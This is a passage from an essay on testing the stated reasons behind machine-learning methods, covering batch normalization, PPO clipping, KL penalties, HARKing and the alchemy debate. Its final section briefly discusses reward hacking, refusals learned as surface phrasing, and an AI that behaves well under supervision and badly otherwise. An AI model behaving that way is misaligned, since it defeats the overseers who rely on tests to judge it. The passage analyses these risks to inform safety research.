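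Another test is to substitute something that should work by the same supposed mechanism and see whether it helps. Santurkar and colleagues also ran this test in reverse, using other ways of rescaling a network's internal values that do not stabilise their distributions. The distributions shifted more than with no normalization, but training improved about as much as with batch normalization. Misra and colleagues' similar experiment with false sums kept the format of the examples but removed the correct mathematics.

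Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, provide a substitution test for clipping. They started from a calculation of how far a policy moves when one probability changes. If an outcome has probability p and training changes it by a small amount δ, the KL divergence is at least about

δ² / ( 2p(1 − p) )

Changing a word's probability p by 0.01 moves the policy by 0.0002 nats when p is 0.5 and by about 0.0026 nats, 13 times as much, when p is 0.98. The researchers therefore dropped clipping and instead excluded from training any response whose words already had an average probability above about 0.86. On arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, training was as stable as with clipping. This supports the view that training needs some limit on how far the policy moves, and that clipping is one of several ways to provide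 it.

The third test is to move the method to a setting where the stated reason does not apply. If the method is just as useful there, it must work for another reason. Darwin used this test in *On the Origin of Species*. Some naturalists had explained the gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull as an adaptation for birth, because the gaps let the head compress. Darwin agreed that the gaps help with birth, but pointed out that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have them too.

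PPO's clipping was meant to handle data from earlier versions of the policy, so it should matter little if the policy hardly changes between batches. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that in training on human feedback, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in each batch on average, and removing it did no harm and perhaps helped slightly.

The limit should also be unnecessary if training updates the policy only once on each batch, because the data is then always fresh. Clipping has no effect in that case. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO with one update per batch, it improved for a while and then collapsed, drifting far from its starting point. The same set-up stayed stable with two updates per batch and clipping active. Adding a small KL penalty to the single-update version did not prevent the collapse, but switching to their own method, which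 doesn't depend on probability ratios, did.

Stale data can't have caused that collapse, so limiting the policy's movement must have had some other benefit in this set-up, perhaps reducing the damage from noisy or badly scaled updates. But removing clipping did not destabilise training within 300 steps with a variant of GRPO that makes smaller updates.

Unsloth's default settings create the same conditions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that clipping can be "enabled without taking effect". A user who sees a clipping threshold of 0.2 in the settings may assume that clipping is protecting the run.

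Each test can mislead if used alone. Two mechanisms may do the same job, so removing only one of them does no harm. A substitute may work for a different reason than the original, and a new setting usually differs from the old one in more than one way. The case against internal covariate shift is strong mainly because several different tests led to the same conclusion. The case for smoothness is weaker because the measurements that first supported it did not hold at the step lengths used in training.

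### Alchemy or engineering

It is less obvious that a mistaken explanation does harm. In an award speech in December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (Windows on Theory, 2018) describes the complaint as being that researchers had come to depend on tricks that work well but that nobody properly understands. Calling the field alchemy did not mean that its methods failed, since alchemists also made useful discoveries.

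Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good but considered inventing new methods equally legitimate. He wrote that in the history of technology, useful devices have "almost always preceded" the theory that explains them. People built steam engines, for example, long before anyone worked out thermodynamics. On this view, a researcher who uses only well-understood methods is like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

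Batch normalization is a good example, for LeCun's side, of how vague ideas can be productive even when they are wrong. A doubtful explanation led Ioffe and Szegedy to a very useful method, and if they had waited for a correct one, other researchers would have gone without the method for years.

But LeCun's argument from the history of engineering defends only using a method without knowing why it works. It doesn't justify presenting a guess as a finding. Ioffe and Szegedy gave a reason why their method worked, and others repeated it. An engineer who says "this works and we don't know why" meets LeCun's standard and also warns other people not to rely on an explanation.

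Rahimi's practical proposals were also less demanding than the word "alchemy" suggests, since they don't require a theory. According to extracts from a 2018 article on MindBlog (2018), Rahimi wanted researchers to delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time to learn what each does, and to check whether an improvement in one area makes results worse in another. Engstrom and colleagues did the first for PPO, but the *DAPO* team did neither when it dropped the KL penalty.

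### Speculation in the form of explanation

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) argued in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that papers often present speculation as explanation, and that readers believe it because it appears in a scientific paper by people who seem to be experts. Their main example was internal covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a network's internal values. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote that batch normalization reduces this shift but never specified how to measure it, so nobody could say whether the claim was true. Another paper soon described it as "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to train.

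Lipton and Steinhardt included their own mistakes. Steinhardt had written that having many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to fool a model, without running any experiment on the number of features. They also praised the paper that introduced dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, for keeping its comparison of the method to sexual reproduction in a section labelled "Motivation", where readers were unlikely to mistake it for evidence.

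The best defence of the usual practice is that a fast, untidy process may produce more knowledge than a slow, careful one. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted some of this. The 2012 paper that started the boom in deep learning combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the experiments were expensive and the result was important, so waiting to test each one would probably have been a mistake. Lipton and Steinhardt also accepted that strict standards could discourage unusual ideas, and that the people who invent methods needn't be the ones who explain them. They replied that most papers need only a few extra days of experiments and more careful wording.

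That reply is convincing for wording, which takes almost no effort, but less so for experiments on large models, where a single training run can be too expensive to repeat for each component. Researchers can still say which of their reasons they have tested. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) is more forgiving. It concludes that internal covariate shift seems not to be a valid explanation, but adds that it deserves no more criticism than thousands of similarly vague claims published every year. This is fair to Ioffe and Szegedy, but the number of similar claims makes the general problem seem worse.

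Lipton and Steinhardt advise authors to ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work, and this question works well as a test of any stated purpose. Someone who relied on the internal covariate shift explanation would have tried to stabilise distributions more thoroughly, and would have rejected the alternatives that Santurkar and colleagues found to work equally well.

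### Reasons that come after the results

Many of the stated purposes of alignment training methods appeared after the methods were already in use. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named one form of this in *HARKing: Hypothesizing After the Results are Known* (1998). HARKing means presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. The main problem is that those results could not have contradicted the hypothesis, because the researcher chose it to fit them.

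Suppose a new training method has no effect, and researchers compare models with and without it on 20 unrelated benchmarks. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the false positive is on a benchmark of factual accuracy, the researchers can write that they designed the method to improve factual accuracy, and readers will think they correctly predicted the result.

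A method that works raises a similar problem, because its success supports every explanation that predicted success. Suppose someone in 2017 considered internal covariate shift and a rival explanation equally likely. Both imply that batch normalization speeds up training, so another fast training run should leave this person's opinion at 50%. Now suppose the network in the noise experiment had a 10% chance of training well if the shift explanation was right and a 90% chance if the rival was. Once it trained well, the odds would be 9 to 1 in favour of the rival. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one experiment for which the explanations predicted different results did more to settle the question than thousands of successful uses.

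Kerr's criticism doesn't apply to every reason given later. It is deceptive to claim that a hypothesis came before the results when it didn't, but a researcher who says openly that an idea came from the results is only proposing something for others to test. Korbak and colleagues, for example, presented their Bayesian account of the KL penalty as a new interpretation, not as what OpenAI had meant in 2019.

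In *Exaptation: A Missing Term in the Science of Form* (1982), Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba pointed out that biologists used "adaptation" both for traits that natural selection built for their present role and for traits that are merely useful now. They proposed "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for another reason, or for none, and later became useful in its present role. Feathers, for example, probably first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. Someone who inferred from modern birds that feathers arose for flight would be wrong about their origin, even though feathers do help birds fly now.

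Reward model ensembles are a fair candidate for an exaptation, something developed for one use and later adopted for another. Researchers first used them to choose which questions to ask human raters, and later to reduce overoptimization of the reward model. Evidence supports the later use, because Coste and colleagues tested it with an experiment that could have shown it didn't work, and Eisenstein and colleagues then found where it stops working.

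The comparison with biology has a weakness. A feather that didn't help an animal fly would not have spread because of flight, so natural selection partly tests whether a trait does what people say it does. A training method can spread because it is the default in a popular library or because a successful model was trained with it, whether or not it does what people say. Gould had long criticised biologists for inventing plausible stories about what each trait is for, and that criticism applies more strongly where nothing removes useless traits.

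The order in which a reason and a result appear is therefore a poor guide to whether the reason is true. It is more useful to ask what result would have counted against the reason, and whether anyone has looked for it. The claim that supervised warm-starts mainly teach format has survived such a test, because Misra and colleagues used wrong examples that could have ruined the final model and did not. The claim that "the penalty prevents divergence from the reference model" can't be tested this way, because it only restates what the penalty measures.

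### When safety depends on the reason

For many purposes, a developer doesn't need the right explanation of why a technique works. Someone training an ordinary image classifier can add batch normalization, see that training is faster, and look no further into the reason. If the technique fails on some new kind of network, the developer will see it in the loss within hours and will have wasted only one run. Measured effects are enough as long as conditions stay close to those under which they were measured.

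The explanation matters when conditions change, because people use it to decide whether the effect will carry over. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses all of them. The laboratory can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. But this estimate applies only to requests like those in the test, and gives no information about how the model would behave when working for days with access to a company's computers.

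The laboratory might still expect the refusals to carry over, but that would depend on why it believes the model refuses. A model could pass the original test because training taught it to weigh the consequences of its actions, or because training mostly taught it to open with "I can't help with that", as Qi and colleagues found in some chat models. The laboratory would have some reason for confidence in the first case but much less in the second, because a model that acts by running a series of commands may never reach the point where it would write those words.

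Failures of safety methods can also be harder to notice, such as when an ensemble's members share an error or a programming mistake disables a KL penalty. A developer who wrongly believes that these methods prevent reward hacking is unprotected against it and has less reason to check for it.

LeCun's argument is weakest here. Engineers improved the steam engine partly by learning from boilers that exploded, which was possible because explosions were obvious and the damage was local. An AI system that behaves well under supervision and badly otherwise might fail unnoticed, and some failures might be too serious to learn from.

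Developers don't need to wait for a complete theory before they use a safety method. Withholding a penalty or an ensemble that helps for unknown reasons would leave people less protected in the meantime. Developers can count on the measured effect under the conditions tested, but they should treat its extension to other conditions as a hypothesis.

The three tests can make such a hypothesis less speculative. Nobody can yet test a method on a system far more capable than its evaluators, but Christiano's proposal to train present systems with deliberately weak evaluators is a partial substitute. If a method is supposed to work because its evaluators can recognise bad behaviour, it should begin to fail as they get worse at recognising it. If it keeps working as well as before, the stated reason is wrong or incomplete, and researchers would need to find out what the method depends on before trusting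 it with a more capable system.
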